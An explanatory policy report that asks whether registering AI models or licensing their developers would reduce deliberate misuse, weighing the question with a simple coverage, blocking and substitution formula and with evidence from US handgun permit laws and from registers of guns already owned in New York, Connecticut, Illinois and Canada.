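# Would registering AI models or licensing their developers reduce misuse?

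## What registration and licensing mean, and how they could reduce misuse

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to control an activity that can cause harm. Under registration, a developer might have to enter a model in an official register. Under licensing, it might need permission before training or releasing the model. Governments use these controls for handguns, pesticides, vaccines and nuclear reactors, and lawmakers in several countries have proposed or passed versions for artificial intelligence. Supporters have many aims, including consumer protection, national security and reducing misuse. Misuse means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as by writing malware, running a fraud or planning an attack with a pathogen. It does not include accidents or models acting against their instructions.

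### Registration, notification and licensing

Registration requires someone to tell an authority that a thing exists and who makes or holds it, but not to get permission. A licence is permission that a person must obtain before acting, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls licensing a "go or don't go" process and separates it from the inspections that come once an activity is under way. Notification is similar to registration, but the developer reports a specific event, such as a large training run or a planned release, and may then proceed. If the law adds a waiting period in which the authority can object, notification starts to work like a licence.

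The name a law gives a scheme is a poor guide to whether it is registration or licensing. The practical test is whether the authority can refuse permission. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides but approves each one only after weighing costs against benefits, which makes the register a licence. Colin Scott, a professor of regulation in Dublin, writes in *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance* that attaching conditions to a registration can have the same effect, perhaps without the procedural rights that licence applicants normally have. The question can arise even for a voluntary scheme. The Center for American Progress (2026) argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the US government's framework for frontier models,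 the most capable general-purpose ones, was voluntary in name only.

Some regulators use registration, permits and licences together. EPA Victoria's *Types of permissions*, a guide from an Australian environmental regulator, assigns registration to low-to-moderate risks, such as dry cleaning, and permits to medium-to-high risks, with licences carrying the heaviest duties.

How much registration or licensing could reduce AI misuse depends heavily on where the model is kept. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. With a hosted model, the file stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users reach the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI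 Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can undo the publication.

### Who would hold the licence

A licence can attach to the developer, the model, the host or the user, and that choice settles what the authority gets to examine.

A developer's licence is like a lawyer's. The authority assesses the firm, its security and its procedures. A model's licence is more like the approval of a medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call schemes of this kind "approval regulation", in which permission depends on prior experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Developers also update their models often, and Guha and colleagues note that a regulator would have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new application. A host's licence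 covers the data centre or cloud service on which a model trains or runs. To get a user's licence, a customer would have to show credentials. For example, a biologist who wanted unrestricted answers about pathogens might have to show a laboratory affiliation, much as a handgun buyer in some US states has to show a permit.

Licences for data centres, training and deployment can be combined. Under a scheme that Smith sketches in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. The reason to license training as well as deployment is that someone could steal or leak a model before its developer applied to release it, as Markus Anderljung and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

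Most AI licensing proposals would license developers, but it is users who misuse the models. Under a handgun permit law, officials check the person who might fire the gun. A developer's licence affects users only indirectly, by placing requirements on the company that are meant to change what its customers can do.

### How a rule could prevent harm

The most familiar approach is screening, in which the authority checks applicants and turns some away. In Scott's example, British licensing of consumer lenders excluded people with convictions for violent crime, for fear that they would use violence to collect debts. Screening AI users could work in the same way. Few would-be fraudsters apply to train a frontier model, so screening developers instead serves to keep powerful models in the hands of a small number of supervised firms. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI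 risks* rejects this aim, which it likens to nuclear non-proliferation.

Registration could deter misuse even if the authority never refuses an application, because people may behave better when they expect it to identify them. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But that register listed the funds themselves, while a register of AI models lists developers, so a criminal who uses a chatbot would not appear in it.

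After a harm, a register can help officials trace a model to its developer, but not always to the user responsible. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares its proposed national registers to company registration, which names an agent on whom a court can serve papers. A register would also let officials see whether two incident reports concern the same system. If the model is hosted, the developer's account records may then identify the user, but if the weights are public, the developer can't see who runs the copies.

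An authority can also make permission depend on safety conditions, which bear more directly on misuse. Smith lists the main candidates: protecting the weights from theft, testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and monitoring what users ask and what the model answers. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot monitor how people use their copies. Those copies do keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it.

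A regulator can also revoke a licence. Where the licence is mandatory, revocation puts the licensee out of business, and that threat makes every other condition enforceable. Scott describes a variant, negative licensing, that keeps this power but does not screen people before they start. Under a British law of 1979, anyone could set up as an estate agent, but the Office of Fair Trading could ban those it found unfit. In AI, revoking a licence would cut off a hosted model for every customer at once. For an open-weight model, it could stop the developer's next release, but copies of the last one would keep running.

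A register alone allows tracing as far as the developer and somewhat deters developers. It cannot screen, impose safeguards or take a model off the market. McKernon and colleagues accept these limits. They leave licensing and mandatory standards out of their design because they judged safety testing too immature in 2024, and they present the register as a base for later rules. Their only addition that could block anything is a requirement that third parties using frontier models check that the models are registered, so an unregistered developer would lose its law-abiding customers.

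Even the modest benefits depend on enforcement. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal register. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them.

### How much misuse a rule could prevent

A simple formula helps to keep the pieces apart:

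reduction in misuse = c × b × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of misuse that passes through the channel the rule covers, b is the share of that misuse the rule blocks or deters, and s is the share of blocked people who find an equally good substitute.

In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts at misuse a year. A rule covers the models used in 600 of those attempts (c = 0.6) and blocks half of the 600, or 300 (b = 0.5). If people switch to another model or method in 70% of the blocked attempts (s = 0.7), 210 attempts continue and 90 end. The rule therefore cuts misuse by 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7), or 9%.

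Because the terms multiply, a single low one keeps the reduction small. In this example, perfect enforcement (b = 1) would raise the reduction to only 18%. Halving the share who find substitutes, with enforcement unchanged, would raise it to 19.5%.

A registration or licensing law does less to reduce misuse if its definition of covered models leaves out dangerous ones. Many proposals cover only models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a Californian bill of the same year. The paper proposes regulating large developers instead, whatever the size of a given model. Firms can also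 design products to fall outside a rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just under the limit.

When people argue about whether a model adds any danger, they are arguing about substitution. Students in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned the chatbots of 2023 about causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues compared those chatbots with Wikipedia and found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, so s was close to 1 for those chatbots and that task. Models have become far more capable since, so the comparison can't be used to estimate s today. But it does show that s has to be estimated separately for each kind of harm, because it is easy to find a substitute for a chatbot that writes scam emails but may not be for one that can plan laboratory work.

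The formula also treats all attempts as alike, which makes the rule look more effective than it is. Skilled and determined people are harder to block, find substitutes more quickly, and may do most of the damage. With AI, they also make misuse easier for everyone else. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it, so that people without those skills can download the result. One such release raises s for the whole population.

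### Delay and rare disasters

Substitutes take time to appear. Suppose a licence keeps a dangerous capability behind a hosted service, and an uncontrolled model with the same capability comes out L months later. Almost everyone the rule blocks then has an alternative, so s approaches 1 and the reduction approaches zero. The control protects for at most L months. With a six-month delay in the invented case above, the rule would prevent about 45 attempts in total, half of the 90 for a full year.

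This delay can recur with each new generation of models. If each generation spends L months under control before an uncontrolled equivalent appears, people outside the licensed channel stay L months behind the frontier. The value of the delay depends on how others use the time. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous to publish once the software's owners have used it to fix them. Developers can also create this kind of delay without a law. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access in stages and published the weights last.

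Small percentage cuts in risk can also matter a lot when the harm is enormous. Imagine, again with invented figures, a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Cutting that chance by 9% would save an average of 90 lives a year, and a six-month delay that completely prevented the attack during that time would save an average of 500 lives once, which is more than most safety rules achieve.

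The weak point of this argument is the 9% figure, which is drawn from ordinary fraud. A group able to grow and spread a pathogen is probably better than most at getting round a licence, so the true reduction could be far smaller. Nobody could check the figure afterwards either, because if an event happens once a century, we can't tell by counting events that it has become 9% less likely. For the largest harms, the case for or against a licence has to rest on reasoning about c, b and s.

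### Reading the evidence

Researchers can count more common harms, and they have often done so to study the older controls on guns and drug chemicals. The simplest method compares the rate of harm before a law with the rate after it. This comparison can easily mislead, because crime rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the law, and legislatures tend to act after a period of high crime, when rates may be about to drop anyway.

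A better estimate needs some idea of what would have happened without the law, and synthetic control is one way to get it. The researcher looks for a weighted average of states that did not pass the law, say 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, whose gun homicide rate followed that of the state under study for years beforehand. After the law takes effect, this average serves as an estimate of what the state's rate would have been without it. If the average is then 5.0 gun homicides per 100,000 people and the state's actual rate is 4.5, the estimated effect is a 10% fall. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researcher repeats the calculation for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. The evidence is weak if a gap that large appears in 8 of 40 other states, and much stronger if it appears in none.

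The method's results can change with the choice of comparison states or the number of years included. If something else changed in the state at the same time as the law, such as policing, the estimate of the law's effect will also include the effect of that change.

Even a sound estimate from guns or drugs can't be turned into a number for AI. A 10% fall is the product of coverage, blocking and substitution in one place, and different combinations can give the same total. A rule that covers everything but blocks little of it can score the same as one with narrow coverage that blocks nearly all it covers. Every part would differ for AI. Only one person can hold a gun at a time and drug chemicals get used up, so a control on new supply can gradually take effect, whereas a file of weights can be copied almost effortlessly and never runs out. Police and hospitals count shootings and overdoses,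 but nobody keeps a comparable count of AI misuse. The older cases can still show which term in the formula made a control less effective, and whether the cause is also present in AI.

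## Permits to buy a handgun in Connecticut, Missouri and other US states

A permit-to-purchase law requires people to pass a background check and get a permit before buying a handgun. Some US states have had such a law for decades, some have never had one, and a few have adopted or repealed one. Researchers have used those changes to estimate how permit requirements affect the number of killings.

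### What the buyer must do

US federal law requires a background check only when a licensed dealer makes the sale. The buyer fills in a form in the shop, and the dealer sends the details to the FBI, which normally answers within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Someone who sells a pistol privately, for example to a stranger who answered an advertisement, has no federal duty to check the buyer. Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024), in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, count 21 states that extend the check to most private sales.

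Under a permit law, a buyer must apply to the police before getting a handgun from any seller. The police search local, state and federal records and often take fingerprints. Connecticut's 1995 law required buyers to apply in person and complete at least eight hours of safety training, and it raised the minimum age from 18 to 21, according to HealthDay's *Tough Handgun Law Linked to Lower Gun-Related Murder Rate in Connecticut*. In Missouri, sheriffs issued the permits from 1921 until the state repealed its law in August 2007. The sheriffs could look at arrest records and civil proceedings that the federal check leaves out, as Williams (2021) points out in *Gun Violence in Black and White*.

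The two systems also differ in what happens when officials are slow. If the federal check at a dealer's counter isn't finished within three days, the sale can go ahead, so the check works like notification with a window for objections. Under a permit law, the buyer can't get the gun until officials issue the permit.

Permit laws reach sales that the dealer check misses. Doucette and colleagues report that people barred from owning guns mostly get them from private sellers or through straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys the gun for them. With a permit law, an honest private seller can ask to see the buyer's permit, and a straw buyer has to deal with a police officer as well as a shop assistant. In the formula above, this raises c, the share of misuse that passes through the controlled channel.

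Almost all the evidence below comes from four states. Eight states and the District of Columbia had permit laws in 2024, but most of those laws are too old for a useful comparison of before and after. Only two of these laws, Connecticut's and Maryland's (2013), were adopted in the previous 30 years. The other two states are Missouri, which repealed its law in full, and Michigan, which repealed part of its law in 2012.

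### Connecticut's law of 1995

Rudolph and colleagues (2015) used synthetic control to estimate how many gun murders Connecticut would have had without its permit law. They drew on 39 states without related policies and on data from 1984 to 2005, according to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of gun studies that use the method. The states they compared with Connecticut included Rhode Island, California and Maryland, CT Mirror reported. According to figures in WTVR (2015), the estimate was 740 gun murders over ten years, and the actual number was 444, or 40% fewer.

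Murders without guns did not fall. A stronger economy or better policing would probably have reduced stabbings and beatings too, so the fall in gun murders seems to have had a cause specific to guns.

Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University, who led the study, told reporters that 40% was a little more than he would have guessed. Other evidence suggests it is too high. A simpler comparison that gave every state the same weight showed a smaller fall, according to the review. In *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), the NSSF, the firearms industry's trade association, attacked the study's choice of years and variables. It had a point about the years, because McCourt and colleagues (2020) estimated a 28% fall in gun homicides when they used data up to 2017, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*. That is still a large effect,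 but nearly a third smaller than the first estimate.

The economist John Lott, a prominent opponent of gun control, objected that ten states had similar laws and the researchers had examined only one. With a single state, it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed in Connecticut in the mid-1990s. Looking at the other permit states would not have helped much, because a law in place since the 1920s leaves no recent period without it for comparison. A state that repealed its permit law offers a better check, because gun homicides should rise after the repeal if the law had been preventing them.

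### Missouri's repeal in 2007

Gun homicides rose in Missouri after the state repealed its requirement for a permit to buy a handgun. Webster and colleagues (2014) compared Missouri with its eight neighbours before the repeal (1999 to 2007) and after it (2008 to 2010), adjusting for other crime and the economy. They estimated that the repeal added 1.1 gun homicides per 100,000 people a year, an increase of 22%. Other homicides hardly changed.

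Missouri was already more violent than most of its neighbours before the repeal, which weakens the comparison between them. The repeal came just before a deep recession, and homicide fell in the years after the downturn. If the recession affected violent states differently from peaceful ones, the comparison would mix the recession's effect with the repeal's.

Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, dealt with this by splitting the neighbouring states into a more violent group and a less violent one. If the recession's effect rose or fell steadily with a state's starting level of violence, comparison with one group would make the repeal look too harmful and comparison with the other too harmless, with the true effect somewhere between. They sorted the states by their rates in 1994 to 1998, before the study period, because sorting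 by rates in the study years would have picked out some states whose rates were unusually high or low at the time and likely to return to normal.

The calculation needs only gun homicide rates per 100,000 people:

| | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change | Missouri's extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 | |
| Arkansas, Illinois, Tennessee (more violent) | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 | 1.3 |
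| Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oklahoma (less violent) | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 | 0.9 |

The repeal therefore added between 0.9 and 1.3 gun homicides per 100,000 people a year, an increase of 17% to 27%. In a state of about six million people, that is roughly 55 to 80 deaths a year. Allowing for random variation widens the range to between 0.6 and 1.7 per 100,000. Webster's original estimate, based on six fewer years of data, was nearly the same.

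Hasegawa and colleagues then ran the same calculation for other states, as if each had repealed a permit law on the same day. Among the 38 states (including Missouri) compared with less violent neighbours, only Oklahoma and Delaware showed a bigger jump than Missouri. Among the 37 compared with more violent neighbours, only Delaware did.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. McCourt and colleagues studied the same repeal over almost the same years and put the rise at 47%, about double the other estimates. They used synthetic control, which gave them a different set of comparison states.

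Missouri's percentages measure the effect of repealing a law, so they also need to be converted before they can be compared with Connecticut's. A 17% to 27% increase after repeal means the rate was 15% to 21% lower with the law in place. McCourt's 47% increase likewise converts to a 32% reduction. Missouri's estimates therefore range from about 15% to 32%, compared with 28% to 40% for Connecticut.

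Other events in Missouri could explain part of the rise. Unrest in the town of Ferguson in 2014 may have made policing less effective, though the state's increase still exceeds that of both groups of neighbours when data after 2013 are excluded. The effect of Missouri's "stand your ground" law is harder to rule out, because the state adopted it at the same time as the repeal. The law widened people's right to use deadly force in public. In the latest edition of its review of gun studies, the US research organisation RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that such laws increase gun homicides, according to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*.

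Sixteen other states adopted stand-your-ground laws within a few years of Missouri. Hasegawa and colleagues found that only Oklahoma had a larger rise than Missouri when compared with less violent neighbours, and none did when compared with more violent ones. The stand-your-ground law is therefore unlikely to have caused all of Missouri's rise. It may still have caused some of it, in which case even the lower figure of 0.9 overstates the effect of the permit law alone.

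### Where the crime guns came from

If the permit law had been keeping guns from criminals, its repeal should have changed which guns police recovered, as well as the number of killings. US officials can trace many recovered guns by serial number to the first retail sale. The law gave criminals who could not easily buy a gun in Missouri a reason to get one that came from another state. After the repeal, more crime guns should have come from Missouri shops, and less time should have passed between sale and crime.

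In trace records up to 2019, the share of guns recovered by Missouri police that had been sold in Missouri rose, as did the share recovered within a year of purchase. The stand-your-ground law would not obviously make crime guns newer or more local, so the records suggest that the change in the permit law was responsible.

They are inconclusive, because lawful sales also seem to have jumped. Williams found that federal background checks for handguns roughly doubled from their level in the years before the repeal. The share of suicides by gun, which researchers use to estimate gun ownership, rose by 24% in St. Louis and in the county that holds most of Kansas City. If many more people buy new guns in Missouri, more new Missouri guns will be stolen or resold and then recovered by police, even if criminals find it no easier to pass a check.

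The doubling may be overstated. RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* warns that federal counts miss sales in states where a permit exempts its holder from a background check. If Missouri's permits had that effect, part of the increase after the repeal would be sales that previously went uncounted.

A permit law may work by screening out dangerous buyers, or by making handguns more trouble for everyone to buy. The studies can't easily separate these two effects. *Firearm licensing laws*, a research summary by County Health Rankings, includes a Massachusetts study that found no short-term effect when the state widened the list of people it disqualified, which hints at the second explanation. Doucette and colleagues report that 40% of people surveyed in Baltimore who had experience of the underground gun market said guns had become harder to find after Maryland's permit law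 took effect, which would fit either explanation.

### Switching to other weapons

A law that keeps guns from would-be killers saves fewer lives if they use knives instead. Webster found no sign of this in statewide figures, since killings without guns stayed about level after the repeal. Williams looked more closely at St. Louis and Kansas City, which had nearly 80% of Missouri's gun violence before 2007, and found that the weapons used in killings did change.

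The study used a version of synthetic control that handles several cities at once, with data from 1981 to 2018. After the repeal, gun homicides of Black residents rose by 13.2 per 100,000, or 19%, while non-gun homicides of Black residents fell by 3.8 per 100,000, or 22%. The shift was mainly among victims aged 15 to 24. Average changes for White victims were small and not statistically significant.

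These two numbers give a rough value for part of s, the share of blocked people who find a substitute. If the repeal added 13.2 gun killings and removed 3.8 others, about 28% of the extra gun killings would have happened anyway with another weapon, and the other 72% were additional deaths. This estimate covers only switching between weapons. The gun homicide figures already include killings by people who get a gun from another source despite the permit law.

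Williams attributes the pattern to fear. Where many people may be armed, carrying a gun and shooting first can seem safer than waiting, so each new gun gives others a reason to get one. If that is right, a permit requirement that stops one purchase can also prevent others.

Policing was also changing in both cities. Weapons arrests of Black suspects fell by 44%. The recession had cut police numbers, and a 2005 state law had made it harder to prosecute people for having guns in their cars. Williams thinks the decline in policing probably contributed to the violence by making it less risky to carry and use a gun. We therefore can't confidently attribute all of the 13.2 to the repeal, and the 28% is uncertain for the same reason.

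### Injuries, young people and partners

Most people who are shot survive, and until recently researchers had hardly studied how permit laws affect them. Doucette and colleagues estimated these laws' effect on hospital admissions for gun injuries between 2000 and 2016. Admissions fell by 32.3% after Maryland adopted its law and rose by 35.7% after Missouri's repeal. Michigan's partial repeal made no statistically significant difference.

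The Missouri figure depends heavily on a forecast. The state's actual admission rate rose by only about 0.2 per 100,000, from 1.54 to 1.73. The estimated effect is 0.46 because the model predicted that the rate would have fallen to about 1.28 without the repeal. More than half of the estimated effect therefore comes from a predicted fall that did not occur, and that prediction is based mostly on North Carolina. However, Doucette and colleagues reran the analysis without each comparison state in turn, and they report that the finding held up.

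The Maryland estimate has only three years of data after the law. RAND used a statistical model to fill gaps in the hospital data. Those data do not separate assaults from accidents and suicide attempts, so any effect on misuse could be larger or smaller than the effect on the totals.

Results for young people vary by state. Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths*, studied deaths at ages 15 to 24. After Connecticut adopted its law, gun homicides and gun suicides both fell in most of the age groups they examined. After Missouri repealed its law, gun suicides rose in every age group, but the results for homicide were less consistent. Results in Maryland and Michigan were mixed. Some of Connecticut's decline may be due to the higher minimum age for buying a handgun, which was part of the same law.

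The evidence that permit laws reduce killings by a partner or former partner comes only from Missouri. *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues, 2025) found that such killings with guns rose by 27.6% there after the repeal, and that those with any weapon rose by 21%. It found no significant change in gun killings by partners in Connecticut, Maryland or Michigan. A permit to buy doesn't affect handguns already in the home, which might explain the weak results after adoption, but not the rise in Missouri.

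Webster co-wrote most of the studies described so far, and several of the others share authors too. They therefore count for less than the same number of results from unconnected teams, though the overlap does not make them wrong. The overlap also makes Williams's work more valuable, because Williams reached a similar conclusion about Missouri using different homicide data and a longer run of years.

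### Permits compared with background checks alone

Every permit includes a background check, so the check alone might explain any effect of the permits. Maryland and Pennsylvania offer a comparison, because in 1996 they extended handgun checks to private sales without adding a permit. McCourt and colleagues estimated that Maryland's gun homicide rate then rose by 17.5%.

Background checks seem unlikely to cause more murders, so the Maryland result more likely reflects other changes there that the method failed to account for. If synthetic control can be that far off in Maryland, it could be wrong by a similar amount in Connecticut or Missouri, where the estimates are not enormously larger. The comparison weakens the case for background checks without permits, and also makes the estimates for permits less certain.

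*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers 48 states and also links permit laws to fewer gun homicides, but finds no such link for universal background checks without a permit. It compares each state with itself over time, so states that have always had few gun homicides do not distort the result. This design can't rule out that states are more likely to pass a permit law when their homicide rate is already falling.

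Background checks without permits may have had disappointing results because the records behind them were incomplete, a reason that no longer applies. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* notes that the earlier studies examined laws from the 1990s, when those records were far less complete. A check against incomplete records will pass many people it should stop.

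Michigan repealed only part of its permit law. It dropped the permit requirement for purchases from dealers, who still had to run the federal check, but kept it for private sales. If permits are effective mainly in private sales, the change should have made little difference to gun injuries, and Doucette and colleagues found none. But their margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of almost 15%.

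### How RAND rates the evidence

RAND grades the evidence on each type of gun law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The grades reflect how sure its reviewers are that an effect exists, not how big it is. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported limited evidence that licensing and permit laws reduce suicides. The Trace (2024) reported that by the 2024 edition, RAND had also found limited evidence that these laws may reduce mass shootings.

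The fifth and final scheduled edition of RAND's review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND (2026) said the edition gave "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides. According to Napoletano, the evidence for this is still graded only "limited". The evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides is graded higher, as moderate, and so is the evidence that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. These higher grades fit poorly with the claim that checks do little without a permit.

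The low grade is understandable because so few states have changed their laws. More studies of Missouri can improve the estimate for Missouri, but they can't show what would happen in Texas. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the evidence on most single gun laws as weak or inconsistent. Permit laws probably reduce gun homicide, since it fell after adoption and rose after repeal, which is hard to explain otherwise, and the tracing evidence is consistent with this. But the 40% estimate is probably too high, and another state that adopted a permit law could not count on even half that reduction.

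### Which features carry over to AI

Handgun permits screen buyers, whereas the usual AI proposal is to license developers. That would be more like licensing gun manufacturers, and these studies provide no evidence about it. A permit for AI users is a closer parallel, which some proposals include and a later section discusses. A company that runs a hosted model could check a user's permit and, unlike a gun seller, would keep some control over the user afterwards.

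Each handgun is also a single physical object, so a straw buyer who gets past the police supplies one gun, and the next criminal needs another purchase, theft or willing accomplice. The police can therefore miss many buyers and still reduce the number of armed criminals. With an open-weight model, one permit holder could supply everyone else, so checking 99% of downloaders correctly would achieve little if the remaining 1% shared the file.

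The same physical limits help to explain why permits seem to work in a country full of guns. Americans bought at least 15 million in 2023 alone, by a federal estimate that RAND cites, so a determined criminal has plenty to steal or borrow. Yet the guns that police recovered in Missouri became newer and more local when the permit went, which suggests that convenience matters even to people who break the law. Finding a seller on the black market takes contacts and carries the risk of arrest or robbery. Downloading a copy of a model takes neither, unless hosting sites and the law make it harder. (Guns that people make at home have begun to weaken the physical limit for firearms too.)

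People who misuse guns and people who misuse AI also differ in how much they plan. In St. Louis and Kansas City, most homicides with a known cause grew out of an argument, according to Williams. If no gun is at hand during a quarrel, the anger may pass, so a permit that only delays a purchase can save a life. Some misuse of AI is also impulsive, such as a teenager making a fake nude picture of a classmate. But a fraud ring or a group planning an attack with a pathogen has time to look for another model. Mass shootings, which killers often plan, are a closer comparison for such groups, and RAND's evidence that permits prevent them is again only limited.

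## Registers of guns already owned in New York, Connecticut and Canada

A permit law applies when someone buys a gun, but to register guns already in private hands, a government has to reach people who bought them legally, often years earlier, and who may see no reason to contact the authorities now. Several US states have tried this with semi-automatic rifles, and Canada tried it with all rifles and shotguns. Compliance seems to have ranged from a few per cent to more than half, but nobody knows the true figure for any of these registers.

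### New York's 4%

New York passed its SAFE Act in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. The act banned the sale of "assault weapons", which it defined as guns with a detachable magazine and at least one military feature, such as a folding stock or a bayonet lug. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it with the state police by April 2014.

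*Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (Smith, 2019) reports that New York at first refused to publish the registration figures, and that a radio host spent two years in court to get them. The figures showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons, according to The Trace. The firearms industry's NSSF put the number of such guns in the state at about a million, which implies a compliance rate of about 4.4%.

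The numerator of that fraction is a police count, but the denominator is a round estimate from an industry with an interest in making the law look futile. News reports disagree on what the estimate measures. Smith gives it as a million guns, The Trace as up to a million owners. If it means owners, the rate is 23,847 in a million, or 2.4%. The estimate may also include guns that no longer needed registering. Removing the folding stock or bayonet lug might have meant that a gun no longer counted as an assault weapon under the law, and some owners will have sold their guns out of state.

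Even so, compliance was poor unless the estimate was far too high. Half the guns would be on the register only if New Yorkers had owned about 89,000 of them, less than a tenth of the industry's figure.

### Connecticut, California and Illinois

Connecticut passed a similar law in 2013, and owners registered about 50,000 guns. The Trace cites a newspaper columnist who relied on industry analysts to estimate that up to 350,000 more were left unregistered. The compliance rate would be 12.5% if 350,000 guns were unregistered and 50% if only 50,000 were. State officials had no estimate. In Connecticut Public's *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It*, Mike Lawlor, the governor's criminal justice adviser, compared asking how many guns were unregistered to asking how many residents possessed illegal drugs.

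When California's first registration window closed in 1990, owners had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 guns, or 2.3%. The register later grew to 145,253 guns, partly because the state kept widening its definition of the guns covered, but by then the estimated total had reached a million.

Illinois offers a better test because it already licensed gun owners, so at least the number of people who might own a banned gun was known. The state banned assault weapons in January 2023 and gave existing owners until 1 January 2024 to register them. By then 29,357 people had declared 68,992 guns, according to the Washington Examiner's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*. The 1.2% in that headline is a share of all licensed owners, most of whom probably had nothing to declare. The rate among people who did own a banned gun depends on whose estimate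 one uses:

| Basis of the estimate | Owners of banned guns | Share who registered by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Gun dealers' association | about 370,000 to 730,000 | 4% to 8% |
| National poll: 20% of gun owners have an AR-15 rifle | about 480,000 | 6% |
| Advocates and experts: "tens of thousands" | under 100,000 | over 29% |

The dealers' range comes from Lincoln Daily News, and the other two estimates appear in NPR Illinois' *After Illinois banned assault weapons, rural gun owners registered very few* (2024). The poll is probably the best of the three, since the pollsters had no stake in the Illinois law. But it covered the whole country and asked about only one of the many types of gun the state had banned. Another 6,200 people registered in January, after the deadline, and counting them would raise the poll-based rate to about 7%.

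### Why owners did not register

The simplest reason is that the authorities had no way to find unregistered guns. In most of the United States no official list shows who owns which rifle, and the police can't search homes at random. The sheriff's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, supported the Illinois law. But it told the Chicago radio station WBEZ that it could discover an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime, and that search warrants for these cases were very hard to get.

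More than 80 sheriffs in Illinois announced that they would not enforce the law. In New York, 52 of the 62 counties passed resolutions against the SAFE Act, and Smith found that police had made 11 arrests for failing to register in about three years. If the industry's estimate is right, that was one arrest for every 87,000 unregistered guns.

Some owners also believed that the government could use a list of guns to confiscate them. Those who missed the Illinois deadline also worried because registering late meant admitting to the police that they had been breaking the law. "You'd basically be saying you have an illegal weapon," one dealer said in NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024).

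In return, owners got little beyond permission to keep a gun they already had. The main benefit was being able to use it in public. A Connecticut dealer who thought the law pointless registered anyway, because owners could not legally take an unregistered rifle out of the house, even to a shooting range.

The states themselves caused some of the low response. Illinois opened its registration website only three months before the deadline and adopted the final rules two weeks after the deadline. Owners who expected the courts to strike the law down also had a reason to wait. The dealer worried about late registration was offering to store customers' guns during the appeals, or to sell them a part that made a banned rifle legal and could easily be swapped out later. The courts have still not settled the matter. Meisel (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Illinois' ban on assault weapons,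 high-capacity magazines* that a federal appeals court upheld the law in July 2026, a week after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to a similar ban in Cook County.

### When the authorities already have a list

Another part of the SAFE Act suggests that owners are more likely to comply when officials can identify them. New York has long required a licence for handguns, and under the act everyone licensed before 2013 had to confirm their details with the state police by the end of January 2018. This applied to more than 370,000 people, and about 80% of them responded, according to GBH (2018). Many of these owners distrusted the state just as much as rifle owners did, and the police had said they would not bring criminal charges for now. But the state already had their names, and the law allowed it to revoke the licence of anyone who ignored the request.

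The two groups also differ in other ways. People who once applied for a licence have shown they are willing to deal with the police, so some of the gap between 4% and 80% would exist regardless of what the state knew.

A register is also less useful if it is out of date. When Canada created a new gun register in the 1990s, its old one listed about 1.2 million handguns and other restricted weapons. Canada told the owners to register them again by January 2003. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) found that three years after the deadline, owners had re-registered only about half. Officials had written to everyone on the old register, but many of its entries were wrong or years out of date.

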